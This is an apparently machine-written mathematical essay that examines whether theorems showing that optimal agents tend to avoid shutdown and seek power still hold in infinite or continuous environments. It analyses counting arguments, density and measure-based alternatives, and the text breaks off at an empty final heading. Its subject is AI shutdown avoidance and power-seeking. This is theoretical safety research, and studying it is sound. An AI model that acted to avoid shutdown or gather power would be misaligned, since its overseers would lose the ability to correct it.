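# Power-seeking theorems in infinite, continuous and unboundedly large state spaces

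## The finite theorem and what finiteness does in it

Power-seeking theorems show that in certain environments, most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open, and in particular to avoid shutdown. Before there were proofs, Steve Omohundro in 2008, and later Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, suggested that a highly intelligent machine would tend to gather power whatever its final goal, because power helps with almost anything. Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computing hardware to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Yann LeCun, Melanie Mitchell and others suspected that people with such worries were attributing human instincts to machines that need not have them.

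*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalized part of this dispute. The heavily revised 2021 version contains the theorems in their general form, and all of them concern environments with finitely many states. Many environments have infinitely many states. For example, a robot's position varies continuously, and a bank balance or a written text has no maximum size. Whether the argument holds in these environments depends on how the proof uses finiteness.

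### States, goals and options

A Markov decision process, or MDP, models an environment as a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and action alone. A reward function assigns a number to every state and represents the agent's goal. A policy assigns an action to every state. The agent receives a reward at each step, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. The agent is far-sighted when γ is near 1 and cares about little beyond the next step when γ is near 0. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy collects more discounted reward from any state.

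In a small example, an agent begins in a start state and chooses once among four terminal states: shutdown, A, B and C. Every action in a terminal state keeps the agent there.

Turner and colleagues describe what a policy does by its *visit distribution*, a discounted tally of the time the agent spends in each state:

f = e(s₀) + γ e(s₁) + γ² e(s₂) + …

Here s₀, s₁, s₂ are the successive states, and e(s) is the list with a 1 in the place of state s and 0 everywhere else. If the environment is random, each term is an average. The visit distribution for the policy of shutting down has a 1 at the start state and γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ) at shutdown. The entries of any visit distribution add up to 1/(1 − γ). If r is the reward function written as a list with one number per state, then a policy with visit distribution f has value f · r, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in the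 two lists.

The whole theory depends on separating the environment from the goal. The environment alone determines which visit distributions the agent can choose from. The goal enters only afterwards, as a list of weights.

Now suppose an observer does not know the agent's goal, but has a probability distribution D over reward functions. The *optimality probability* of an action is the probability that at least one optimal policy takes it when the reward function comes from D. The second quantity, POWER, measures how well placed a state is for pursuing goals in general:

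POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V(s, γ) − R(s) ]

V(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward that the agent can get from s under the reward function R, and E is the average over D. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s, which the agent can't control, and the factor in front keeps POWER from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has POWER 1/2, the mean of one draw. The start state has POWER 4/5, the expected maximum of four draws. One action seeks more power than another if the states it leads to have more POWER on average.

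A power-seeking action can be less likely to be optimal than the alternative. Turner and colleagues give an example, again with uniform rewards and γ = 1. One action takes a detour through a better-connected state with POWER 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3. The other leads to a state with POWER 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3.

Both quantities also depend strongly on D. If D puts all its probability on the reward function that gives 1 at shutdown and 0 elsewhere, shutting down is certain to be optimal, and the shutdown state has the highest possible POWER. Early versions of the theory avoided this by assuming IID rewards, drawn independently for each state from the same distribution. The 2021 version replaces that assumption with a counting argument.

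### What "most" means

The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that result from permuting which states get which rewards. The small case has five states, so a reward function with five distinct values has an orbit of 5! = 120 members. The agent receives the start state's reward whatever it does, so it is enough to consider the 4! = 24 ways of assigning four distinct rewards to the four final states. The highest reward lands on shutdown in 6 of these and on A, B or C in the other 18 (30 and 90 in the full orbit). Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for three quarters of the orbit at every γ strictly between 0 and 1, since the agent picks the final state with the highest reward.

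Distributions over reward functions also have orbits, because permuting the states permutes the distribution. For two quantities f₁ and f₂ that depend on the distribution, Turner and colleagues write that f₁ ≥ f₂ for *most* distributions when, in every orbit, at least as many members have f₁ > f₂ as have f₁ < f₂.

This "most" is weaker than the everyday word. Orbit members for which the two quantities are equal count for neither side, so an exact tie satisfies the definition, and so does an orbit in which the two are equal for every member (that of the constant reward function, for instance). To rule out a general tie, the theorems have a second clause giving conditions under which the reverse inequality does *not* hold for most distributions. But the definition is strong in one respect, because it covers every orbit, including that of a single known reward function. When rewards are IID,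 permuting them leaves their distribution unchanged, so the orbit has only one member and "most" reduces to an inequality about that distribution.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the word presupposes the counting measure on each orbit, which gives every rearrangement of the rewards the same weight, although in practice designers may be far more likely to specify some than others. The philosopher David Thorstad has since criticised the conclusions people draw from the theorems.

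### The proof by swapping

One reward function in the orbit gives 10 to shutdown, 7 to A, 4 to B and 1 to C, so shutdown is best. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and A makes A best. The same swap turns every reward function that gives shutdown the top reward into one that gives A the top reward. No two functions that favour shutdown turn into the same function, because repeating the swap recovers the original. So at least as many functions favour A as favour shutdown.

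The general proof replaces single states with sets of options. Call the two sets Small and Large. Large *contains a copy of* Small if there is a way of swapping some pairs of states, leaving the rest in place, that turns Small into part of Large. Such a rearrangement, which undoes itself when repeated, is an involution. Suppose that under some reward function Small's best option beats everything in Large. Then apply the involution to the rewards:

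1. Large now includes an option worth as much as Small's best option was before, namely the swapped version of that option. So Large's best is at least as good as Small's best used to be.
2. Each option in Small is now worth what its swapped version was worth before. That swapped version lies in Large, so Small's best is now no better than Large's best used to be.

Strung together, the comparisons read:

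Small after ≤ Large before < Small before ≤ Large after

The strict inequality in the middle is the assumption, and the two ends show that Large wins after the swap. Since the involution sends different members of the orbit to different members, those under which Small wins cannot outnumber those under which Large wins. The same reasoning works for average values under a distribution, which gives the POWER results.

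For optimality probability, the swap must also leave any options in neither set as they were. An option is optimal only if it beats those too, so if the swap changed them, an option would face different alternatives before and after.

A single swap guarantees only half of the orbit. The small case reached three quarters because it used three swaps, exchanging shutdown with A, with B, and with C. Each swap sends the 6 reward functions that favour shutdown to a different group of 6, which makes 18. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, a 2020 blog post by one of the early theorems' authors, gives a similar rule, that a symmetry that occurs twice makes the option-preserving choice at least twice as likely. In the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues still treat the general version as an open question, and ask whether a million involutions guarantee a more pronounced tendency than one.

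### Average reward and shutdown

The requirement that Large contain an exact copy of Small is hard to satisfy when γ is below 1, because visit distributions depend on when the agent reaches a state as well as which state it reaches. Suppose the agent must spend one step in a corridor state before reaching A, B or C. Shutting down now puts weight γ/(1 − γ) on one state, while every alternative puts γ on the corridor and γ²/(1 − γ) on a final state, so no swapping of states can turn the shutdown distribution into any of the others.

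The conclusion can then fail outright. Suppose γ is 1/2 and the rewards 1000, 999, 990, 900 and 0 are assigned to shutdown, the corridor, A, B and C in some order. Shutting down is optimal whenever its reward exceeds the average of the corridor's reward and the best of the other three. This happens in 66 of the 120 arrangements, a majority of the orbit, even though the corridor leads to three final states and shutdown is only one. The reason is that an agent going through the corridor receives the corridor's reward as well as a final state's, and one low reward can pull the average below shutdown's.

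At γ = 1 the corridor no longer affects the result. Turner and colleagues define the *recurrent state distribution* of a policy as the limit of (1 − γ) f as γ goes to 1, which is the long-run share of time the policy spends in each state. One step in a corridor has a share of zero. Only these long-run shares matter for an agent that maximises average reward per step, so the split in the corridor environment is again 90 arrangements against shutdown and 30 for it.

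Their main result, Theorem 6.13, concerns agents of this sort. Let D′ and D be two sets of recurrent state distributions that the agent can bring about from its present state, and let D contain a copy of D′. Suppose also that D and D′ share no states with any other such recurrent state distribution that is uniquely best for at least one reward function. Then, for most distributions over reward functions, an average-optimal policy is at least as likely to end up in D as in D′. If D has another member outside the copy that is uniquely best for at least one reward function, the reverse does not hold for most distributions over reward functions.

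Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent can remain for ever. If the agent can also reach at least one other such state with certainty, then under most distributions an average-optimal policy is at least as likely to end up elsewhere as in that state. If it can reach a third such state with certainty, the reverse statement is false.

Reading the corollary as a result about shutdown avoidance takes one more step, because in general it concerns where the agent ends up, not what it passes through on the way. For most goals, a robot that can idle in the middle of a room will not stay on that spot for ever, but it may well cross it. An agent cannot leave shutdown, however, so one that is to end up elsewhere must never enter it. Turner and colleagues therefore conclude that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. Their example is Pac-Man without its usual score,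 where one direction leads at once to a "game over" state and the others leave thousands of long-run outcomes open.

Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness in an environment can make the similarity condition hard to meet, which limits how widely the theorem applies. Pac-Man with ghosts that move at random would be an example. For a simpler case, suppose the agent can either shut down or take a gamble that leads to A or B with equal chance. The long-run distribution of the gamble has two entries of 1/2, while that of shutdown has a single entry of 1. Swapping states only rearranges these entries, so neither distribution can be a copy of the other. If the rewards 10, 9 and 0 are assigned to shutdown, A and B, shutting down is optimal in 4 of the 6 possible arrangements.

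POWER is continuous at γ = 1, so an action that strictly seeks power there also does so for γ close enough to 1. The paper does not prove a similar link between optimality probability for γ near 1 and the average-reward result, and leaves this to future work. It conjectures that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources.

### One shutdown state against N others

The small case extends to any number of final states. Suppose the agent chooses once between shutdown and N alternatives, all terminal. If the rewards are distinct, there are (N + 1)! ways to assign them to the final states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in N! of these, which is a share of 1/(N + 1).

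A different argument gives the same number when rewards are IID from a continuous distribution. Ties have probability zero, so exactly one final state has the highest reward, and all N + 1 are equally likely to be that state. Shutdown is therefore optimal with probability 1/(N + 1), which is 1/4 for N = 3, 1/10 for N = 9 and 1/100 for N = 99. The probability is the same whether the rewards are uniform, normal or heavily skewed.

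The two calculations agree because, once we fix which N + 1 numbers the IID draw produces, every assignment of those numbers to states is equally likely. The IID probability is therefore an average of orbit counts, each of which equals 1/(N + 1). With finitely many states, counting permutations and choosing a distribution can thus give the same answer, but nothing so far guarantees this for other kinds of environment.

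### How far the authors claim the results extend

Finiteness was on the list of simplifying assumptions from early on. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* goes through the restrictions in the first version of the theory and marks which of them later work had removed:

| Assumption in the first version | Status in 2020 |
|---|---|
| The agent cares only about average reward over time | relaxed |
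| The environment is deterministic | relaxed |
| The next state depends only on the current state and action | relaxed |
| Rewards are IID, bounded and continuous | not relaxed |
| The agent is optimal | not relaxed |
| The environment is finite and fully observable | not relaxed |

The orbit argument of 2021 removed the IID assumption but left the last two rows of the table in place. Turner and colleagues define an MDP as having finite sets of states and actions, and they write in their discussion that the results apply only to optimal policies in finite MDPs, though "we expect the key conclusions to generalize". They also caution that many real tasks are only partly observable, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that the theorems do not prove that a superintelligent system would seek power. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the counting argument from reward functions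 to other kinds of parameters.

The expectation that the conclusions generalise may well be right, but it is stated without proof. Arguing for it requires more than deleting the word "finite", because the paper relies on finiteness in at least five separate ways.

1. **Reward is a finite list.** A reward function is one number per state, so a distribution over goals is a distribution over ordinary finite-dimensional space, and a permutation of states is a square table of zeros and ones that acts on the list. Writing down IID uniform rewards takes no more effort than rolling several dice. With a continuum of states, a reward function is an arbitrary function on that continuum, and what counts as a reasonable random one is a real question.

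2. **The orbit can be counted.** With |S| states, a reward function has at most |S|! rearrangements. "At least as many" therefore compares two whole numbers, and a one-to-one map from one group into the other settles the comparison.

3. **An optimal policy always exists.** Finitely many states and actions allow only finitely many deterministic policies, and in a finite MDP one of these is optimal for any given reward function. In the four-way choice there are only four visit distributions from the start state, and one of them must be best. POWER and optimality probability both presuppose such a best option. An unending list of final states with rewards 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on does not have one.

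4. **Long-run behaviour settles down.** In a finite MDP every policy has a recurrent state distribution whose entries add up to 1, so the long-run shares account for all of the agent's time. Theorem 6.13 compares sets of these distributions. An agent with infinitely many states ahead of it can keep moving and never return to any of them, in which case its share of time in each single state is zero.

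5. **The limit as γ goes to 1 is well behaved.** Turner and colleagues show that for a fixed reward function the set of optimal policies changes only finitely often as γ varies. Their bound is 2|S| + 1 times the number of pairs of visit distributions, summed over all states. Past some γ below 1 the optimal policies therefore stop changing, and "optimal at γ = 1" has a clear meaning. The continuity of POWER at γ = 1 relies on finiteness in a similar way: the proof takes the largest of finitely many slopes and multiplies it by |S|.

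The swap itself is not on this list. The four-part comparison between Small and Large needs only an involution that maps Small into Large, and it holds for any number of states if the values are finite and "best" means the least upper bound where no single option is best. Every goal that favours shutdown still has a partner that favours something else, but the step from that pairing to a claim about *most* goals relied on a finite count.

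## Counting permutations of infinitely many states

In set theory, a set X has at least as many members as a set Y if each member of Y can be paired with a different member of X, even when the sets are infinite. The swap in the finite proof produces such a pairing. Turner and colleagues' definition of "most" therefore applies unchanged to an infinite orbit, and the swap still proves the same result. But in an infinite orbit, pairings in the opposite direction also exist.

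### A tie between infinities

Suppose the agent chooses once between shutdown and infinitely many alternatives A₁, A₂, A₃, …, all of them final states. The rewards are 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, one for each final state. They are distinct and the largest is 1, so every way of assigning them to the final states gives a single best one.

Swapping the rewards of shutdown and A₁ pairs each arrangement that favours shutdown with one that favours A₁. So at least as many arrangements favour avoiding shutdown as favour shutdown, just as in the finite case.

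Now take any arrangement at all and shift it. Shutdown gets the reward 1. A₁ gets the reward one rank below the one that shutdown had, A₂ gets the reward one rank below the one that A₁ had, and so on down the list. For example:

| | Shutdown | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ | A₄ | A₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| After | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/6 |

The new arrangement uses every reward once and favours shutdown. Reversing the shift recovers the old arrangement, so no two old arrangements produce the same new one. The arrangements that favour shutdown are therefore as numerous as all arrangements, and in particular as numerous as those that oppose it. With finitely many final states the shift is impossible, because there is no lower rank for the state with the lowest reward to move to.

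In this orbit, avoiding shutdown is optimal for "most" reward functions, and so is shutting down. The same holds in the orbit of every reward function with distinct values and a best final state. The two sets of reward functions each have as many members as there are real numbers, so "at least as many" no longer favours either action.

Some orbits are not tied. If the reward is 1 at one final state and 0 at all the others, the orbit has one member for each final state. Shutting down is optimal for only one of these infinitely many members. The definition requires its inequality to hold in every orbit, so this orbit rules out a proof that shutting down is optimal for most reward functions. But it supports the original claim only weakly, because it depends on reward functions that give nearly all outcomes the same reward.

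### Copies in both directions

A single shutdown state cannot contain a copy of an infinite set, but shutdown can consist of many states. In Turner and colleagues' version of Pac-Man, the "game over" screen shows the final configuration of the game, so different deaths can lead to different terminal states. Similarly, a machine with unlimited memory could be shut down with any of infinitely many records in its memory.

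Suppose an agent chooses in one step among the terminal states Off₁, Off₂, Off₃, … and On₁, On₂, On₃, …. Swapping each Offₙ with On₂ₙ maps the off states onto the even-numbered on states, so the on states contain a copy of the off states plus infinitely many other states. Swapping each Onₙ with Off₂ₙ likewise shows that the off states contain a copy of the on states plus infinitely many others. Any two disjoint, countably infinite sets of such terminal states contain copies of each other.

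This makes part of Theorem 6.13 false in the infinite case. If D contains a copy of D′ and another option that is uniquely best for some reward function, the finite theorem rules out D′ doing at least as well as D for most distributions. The on states (D) and off states (D′) meet this condition. But the off states also contain a copy of the on states, so by the swap argument they do at least as well as the on states for most distributions.

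The failure comes from how Turner and colleagues prove the denial. They use IID rewards, whose orbit has only one member, instead of counting permutations. They then show that in a finite environment the further option makes the larger set strictly more likely to contain an optimal choice. Adding one option to an already infinite set need not increase that probability.

States that form a continuum behave in the same way. Suppose a robot can stop permanently at any point in a corridor 1000 centimetres long, and stopping in the first centimetre switches it off. An involution can swap each position x in this shutdown zone, where 0 ≤ x < 1, with the position 1 + 999x. These new positions fill the rest of the corridor, from 1 up to but not including 1000, so the one-centimetre zone contains a copy of the other 999 centimetres.

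That still counts as a copy, even though the swap stretches every distance by a factor of 999. A permutation of states is any one-to-one rearrangement of them, and it doesn't have to preserve distances. Georg Cantor showed in the 1870s that even the points of a line segment and a square can be paired one-to-one.

### Counting over a finite group

One way to make counting possible again is to permute only finitely many states at a time. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove the theorem needed for this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. The theorem also answers whether many symmetries guarantee a stronger tendency than one, which the 2021 paper left open.

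The setting is broader than optimal choice. A decision procedure takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and returns the probability of choosing an outcome in a set A or a set B. The procedure is *n-retargetable* from A to B if, for each orbit, n permutations meet three conditions. First, each permutation turns every parameter in the orbit that favours A into one that favours B. Second, the procedure accepts the new parameters. Third, different permutations or different starting parameters always produce different new parameters. Every orbit then contains at least n times as many parameters that favour B as favour A.

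Turner and Tadepalli use the example of Pac-Man, who can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Two swaps give a ratio of 2 to 1 against death, just as three swaps gave 3 to 1 against shutdown in the choice among four final states. They say that no permutation retargets the procedure from fruit back to death, since there are two fruits and only one death. This reasoning doesn't carry over to the on and off states, because they form two infinite sets and retargeting works both ways.

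The theorem requires a finite group of permutations, but it allows an infinite environment. A group of permutations is a collection that contains the reverse of each member and the result of applying any two members in turn. In the example with a single shutdown state and infinitely many alternatives, we can meet this requirement by allowing only permutations of shutdown, A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ. All other states keep their rewards.

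Suppose a bounded reward function makes shutdown strictly better than the least upper bound of the alternatives. Swapping shutdown with each of A₁ to Aₙ in turn makes that alternative best, which gives n different reward functions that favor an alternative over shutdown. The theorem applies, so the permuted reward functions that favor an alternative outnumber those that favor shutdown by at least n to 1, as in a finite choice against n alternatives. If A₅₀ has the best reward and n is 10, no permutation in the group moves that reward, so none of the permuted reward functions makes shutdown best, which agrees with the bound. Because n can be any number, this is a meaningful result about one shutdown state among infinitely many alternatives.

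The ratio is at least n to 1 in each finite group, but this does not carry over to a single count over one large group. The permutations that move only finitely many states form a group that contains all the finite groups just described. If the starting arrangement gives 1 to shutdown, 1/2 to A₁, 1/3 to A₂ and so on, its orbit under this larger group is countably infinite. The shift from the table pairs the orbit's members exactly as before, so the two sides are the same size.

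When there are infinitely many off states and infinitely many on states, finite groups give no stable answer about which is favored. Suppose a group permutes one off state and nine on states, and the best reward lies on one of these ten. Of the 10! = 3,628,800 arrangements, 362,880 put the best reward on the off state and 3,265,920 put it on an on state, which favors being on by 9 to 1. A group that permutes nine off states and one on state favors being off by 9 to 1. Larger groups can disagree in the same way, since k off states and 9k on states favor being on by 9 to 1 however large k becomes, while 9k off states and k on states favor being off by the same ratio.

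### Limits along growing finite sets

Most people who model an infinite environment on a computer truncate it to a finite size and hope that the answer converges as the size grows. We can do the same with the counting argument by listing the final states in some order, keeping the first N, and applying the finite count to those. If the rewards are distinct, the share of arrangements that put the highest reward in a given set of states equals the share of the N states that belong to the set. As N grows, this share may approach a limit, which number theorists call the *density* of the set in that list.

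Once a single shutdown state appears on the list, it makes up 1/N of the first N states, so its density is zero in any order. The same is true of any finite number of shutdown states. This agrees with the result from finite groups and gives some support to the idea that the finite theorem describes large environments with one or a few shutdown states.

An infinite set of shutdown states can have any density. For example, a corridor could be endless in both directions, with a shutdown room every metre to the left and a working room every ten metres to the right. The agent picks one room and stays in it.

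- Listing the rooms alternately, the first on the left, the first on the right, the second on the left and so on, gives shutdown a density of 1/2.
- Listing the rooms by distance gives it 10/11, because within any large distance there are ten shutdown rooms for every working room.
- Listing ten working rooms after each shutdown room gives 1/11.
- Putting the shutdown rooms only at places 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on gives zero, since the first N places then include only about √N of them.

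Every list contains the same rooms, each exactly once, so reordering them changes neither the environment nor the set of possible goals. The share of shutdown rooms among those counted so far may not approach a limit. If the list has one shutdown room, then two working rooms, then four shutdown rooms, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last, that share keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

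Ordering the states by distance is a substantive assumption about which sets of rooms are large. This order seems more natural than the last two, and there may be good grounds for it in a particular application, perhaps because designers are more likely to write goals about nearby rooms. The MDP in this example provides no such grounds, because it doesn't include designers and every room is one step away.

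### Almost all reward functions

Mathematicians can also say that nearly every member of an infinite collection has some property without using permutations, most obviously by using volume. The set of reward functions with a given property has an ordinary volume when there are finitely many states, but no useful volume of this kind exists when there are infinitely many.

When there are infinitely many states, a volume that doesn't change when a set is moved can't be used to say what share of goals favours shutdown. Hunt, Sauer and Yorke's *Prevalence* gives the standard reason, which is easy to see for bounded reward functions on a countable set of states. Let the distance between two functions be the supremum, over all states, of the difference between their rewards, and let the ball of radius ε around a function contain every function less than ε away. Adding ε/2 to the central function's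 reward at A₁ alone, then at A₂ alone, and so on, gives one new function for each state. The balls of radius ε/4 around these new functions do not overlap, and all of them fit inside the original ball. They also have equal volumes, since each is a shifted copy of the others. Infinitely many equal volumes have a finite sum only if each is zero, so either the large ball has infinite volume or every small ball has volume zero.

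Baire category, which René Baire introduced in 1899, describes how large a set is without using volume. A set of reward functions is *open* if, whenever it contains a function, it also contains all functions sufficiently close to it. It is *dense* if every reward function has members of the set arbitrarily close to it. A property is *generic* if it holds for every function that belongs to all the sets in some countable sequence of open dense sets.

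Hunt and colleagues object that a generic property can still have probability zero. The Liouville numbers, which fractions approximate extremely well, are generic among the real numbers but have total length zero. Hunt and colleagues instead propose *prevalence*. A property is prevalent if the exceptions to it form a *shy* set. A set S is shy if some probability distribution, confined to a compact set, gives probability zero to S and to every translate of S. A translate of S is made by adding one fixed function to every member of S. Compact sets are, roughly, closed sets that finitely many balls of any chosen radius can cover. In finite dimensions, the shy sets are those of volume zero. In infinite dimensions, prevalence leads to theorems such as "almost every continuous function on an interval is nowhere differentiable."

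In the power-seeking argument, prevalence can settle the minor question of how common it is for shutdown to tie exactly with the least upper bound of the alternatives. If we start from any bounded reward function and raise only shutdown's reward by a random amount between 0 and 1, at most one amount produces a tie, so a tie has probability zero. The reward functions with ties therefore form a shy set, and under almost every bounded reward function shutdown is strictly better or strictly worse than that bound.

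Neither genericity nor prevalence can establish that most reward functions favour shutdown, or that most oppose it. Suppose a reward function gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else. Changing each reward by less than 1/2 leaves shutdown best, so every function in the ball of radius 1/2 around this one favours shutdown. Similarly, every function in some ball around the function that gives 1 to A₁ and 0 elsewhere opposes shutdown. Generic sets are dense by Baire's theorem, and Hunt and colleagues show that prevalent sets are dense too. A dense set has members in every ball, so neither the functions that favour shutdown nor those that oppose it can form a generic or prevalent set.

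Category and prevalence also fail to detect the majority when there are four final states, although the finite theorem gives a majority of three to one. They only distinguish negligible sets from non-negligible ones, and the minority, a quarter of the reward functions, is not negligible.

The category result also depends on what "close" means. Suppose we admit unbounded reward functions too, and call two functions close when they nearly agree on some long but finite list of states. However long the list is, we can change any function to give a huge reward to a state outside it, and the new function will still be close to the original. The functions that favour shutdown therefore no longer contain a ball, and those that give some alternative a higher reward than shutdown form an open dense set, so opposing shutdown is now generic.

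But the same reasoning applies to A₁, A₂ and every other final state, so a generic reward function has no best final state. Its rewards also have no upper bound on either the on states or the off states, so the two sets are tied. Prevalence still gives no verdict, even about a single shutdown state. A distribution confined to a compact set keeps the reward of each state within some bounds, so subtracting large enough amounts from the rewards of the alternatives guarantees that shutdown has the highest reward. The functions that favour shutdown are therefore not shy, and a similar translation shows that those that oppose it are not shy either.

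### A size for sets of states

When one shutdown state is compared with infinitely many alternatives, finite groups and growing lists both agree with the finite theorem. When there are infinitely many off states and infinitely many on states, both methods depend on the relative size of the two sets. Counting gives that relative size in a finite environment, but in an infinite one it must be specified separately, because states, actions and transition probabilities do not determine it.

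The result for the robot's corridor depends on how we measure size. If we use length, we can cut the corridor into 1000 slices of one centimetre, one of which is the shutdown zone, and permute them without stretching. Take any bounded reward function whose least upper bound is higher on one slice than on all the others. Permuting the slices produces 999 reward functions that favour the rest of the corridor for every one that favours shutdown. But someone might instead judge that the shutdown zone and the rest of the corridor are equally large, perhaps because designers refer to the two equally often. Swapping x with 1 + 999x then preserves size, and a group containing only this swap and the permutation that moves nothing produces one reward function that favours shutdown and one that favours the rest of the corridor.

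Both calculations are correct for the same robot in the same corridor. Anyone who defends one of the ratios also has to defend the measure of size it depends on, whether they state that measure directly or introduce it through a probability distribution over reward functions.

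## Random goals over a countable infinity of states

With a probability distribution over reward functions, we can calculate how likely the agent is to have a goal that favours shutdown, rather than counting such goals. The two approaches agreed in a finite environment with IID rewards. When the final states form an infinite list, probability gives definite answers where counting gave a tie or a ratio that changed with the ordering. But if the distribution treats all states alike, the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and if it doesn't, they depend on which states it puts first.

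### Two infinite-dimensional spaces

Two different spaces can have infinitely many dimensions here, and it is easy to confuse them.

The space of reward functions has one dimension for each final state. With four final states and rewards between 0 and 1, ordinary volume gives a uniform distribution over the reward functions. If there are countably infinitely many final states, the space has infinitely many dimensions.

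The other is the space of *distributions over* reward functions, which has infinitely many dimensions even if the environment has a single state. Suppose that state's reward lies between 0 and 1. To describe a distribution over it, we have to give the probability of each half of the interval, then of each quarter, then of each eighth, and so on. In general, no finite list of numbers determines all of these probabilities.

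"Most" also covers distributions over reward functions, so replacing it with a probability may require a distribution over those distributions. In that case, the space of distributions over reward functions matters however small the environment is.

### What does not exist and what does

Lebesgue measure generalizes length, area and volume to higher dimensions. It is translation-invariant, which means that moving a set does not change its measure. The packing of small balls into a large one, which ruled out a useful volume for bounded reward functions, also proves a general theorem about separable Banach spaces, which Eldredge (2016) states in *Analysis and Probability on Infinite-Dimensional Spaces*. These are complete vector spaces with a notion of length, in which some countable set comes arbitrarily close to every point. If such a space has infinitely many dimensions, any translation-invariant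 measure on its Borel sets either gives zero to every set or gives infinity to every nonempty open set. Eldredge also gives a quick reason to expect this result. Doubling the radius of a ball in n dimensions multiplies its volume by 2ⁿ, which has no sensible value when n is infinite.

A weaker requirement, that translation never turns a set of size zero into one of positive size or the reverse, fails too. The normal distribution meets this requirement in finitely many dimensions. Hunt and colleagues point out that in the usual infinite-dimensional spaces no measure does, apart from the zero measure and measures too large to split into countably many finite pieces. For example, if we draw every state's reward independently from a normal distribution with mean 0, the average of the first n rewards tends to 0 with probability 1 as n grows. Adding 1 to every reward moves the set of reward functions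 whose average tends to 0 onto the set whose average tends to 1, which has probability 0 under the original distribution.

Probability distributions on infinite lists of rewards still exist. Eldredge's first example is the infinite product, in which each entry is an independent draw from the same distribution. If each draw is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that the first three rewards are all below 1/2 is 1/8, regardless of the later rewards. Turner and colleagues describe IID uniform rewards as the maximum-entropy distribution in the finite case, meaning roughly that it builds in the least information about the goal. The infinite product with uniform draws extends this distribution to an infinite list.

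The product stays the same when states swap rewards, which is the invariance the power-seeking argument uses when it permutes states. The product is not translation-invariant, but the argument does not involve translating reward functions.

### A distribution over distributions

*Categorical-measure-theoretic approach to optimal policies tending to seek power*, a forum post by jacek, is the most direct attempt to replace orbits with probabilities. In jacek's view, a claim about "most" distributions should mean that the claim holds with probability above 1/2 under some broad, uninformative prior over distributions. An orbit contains only the rearrangements of a single distribution, so comparisons within orbits don't show how common the different orbits are. The post adds that arbitrary permutations ignore the structure of the environment, and that the orbit-based definition of "most" comes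 close to assuming the conclusion.

The complaint is fair if the word is read in its ordinary English sense, but the gap is smaller than it looks. In a finite environment, the theorem's conclusion holds under any prior that gives equal weight to the rearrangements of a distribution, however the prior divides its weight among orbits, so the disagreement is about whether rearrangements deserve equal weight.

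Before we can ask for the probability that one state has more POWER than another, the set of distributions for which this is true has to be *measurable*, meaning that it belongs to the sets to which a measure assigns a size. jacek proves that it is, for finite environments, in roughly these steps:

1. For a fixed reward function R, the difference between the two states is [V(s₁) − R(s₁)] − [V(s₂) − R(s₂)]. Each R(s) is one entry in a list, and each V(s) is the largest of finitely many weighted sums of entries. Both are measurable functions of R.
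2. The difference in POWER is the average of this quantity over the distribution, times a positive constant.
3. The average of a measurable function varies measurably with the distribution. The set of distributions for which the average is at least zero is therefore measurable.

The first step assumes there are finitely many policies. An infinite environment may have uncountably many, and the least upper bound of uncountably many measurable functions need not be measurable. This problem does not arise for a single choice among countably many final states.

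The post then tries two priors. The first comes from the Giry monad, a construction that turns each space into the space of probability distributions on it. In jacek's version, the prior draws one reward function uniformly and returns the distribution that puts all its probability on that function. Suppose we compare shutdown with a state from which the agent can go on to A, B or C. Shutdown's POWER is its own reward, and the other state's POWER is the highest of the rewards of A, B and C, so the other state has more POWER with probability 3/4, the same as the earlier result for IID uniform rewards.

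The second prior is a *Dirichlet process*, which draws random distributions that vary around a chosen central distribution. A parameter α controls how closely the draws follow that centre. jacek centres the process on uniform rewards and finds that the expected probability of any set of reward functions equals its probability under the uniform distribution.

In the choice between shutdown and three alternatives, the reward functions that favour shutdown receive a probability of 1/4 on average. The share of random distributions that give them more than 1/2 is 1/8 when α is 4, approaches 1/4 as α shrinks to zero, and approaches zero as α grows. This prior therefore attaches a number to "most distributions", but that number depends on the chosen centre and α. jacek considers both attempts unsuccessful because they make the uniform distribution "too central" and leave out many distributions.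 A Dirichlet process, for example, produces only discrete distributions.

In the comments, a reader asks why jacek is still optimistic, and the reply misstates the obstacle. It gives [0,1]^ℕ, the space of infinite sequences of numbers between 0 and 1, as an example of a space where no subset can have positive measure. The reply argues that halving an interval gives two equal parts, halving both sides of a square gives four, and in the limit no measure is left for the pieces.

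But the infinite product of uniform distributions is a measure on this space, and it gives 1/2 to the lists whose first entry is below 1/2. Halving the first n sides gives boxes of measure 1/2ⁿ. Halving every side gives boxes of measure zero, just as a single point on a line has length zero. These boxes can still fill the cube, because there are uncountably many of them and a measure only has to add up over countably many disjoint sets. The theorem that no infinite-dimensional Lebesgue measure exists concerns vector spaces, where a translation can move a set any distance in any direction, and the cube is not a vector space. If shifts wrap around from 1 to 0 in each coordinate, the product measure is shift-invariant.

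The example also uses a space of reward functions, but the post needed a prior on the space of distributions over reward functions.

The same comment suggests making the space smaller by grouping reward functions into equivalence classes. For example, if functions count as equivalent when they agree at 0, the space collapses to the real line. That restores Lebesgue measure but not a uniform prior, since the line has infinite length. Grouping reward functions that induce the same behaviour might still help, but neither jacek nor the reader who replied offered a concrete prior.

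### What permutation symmetry allows

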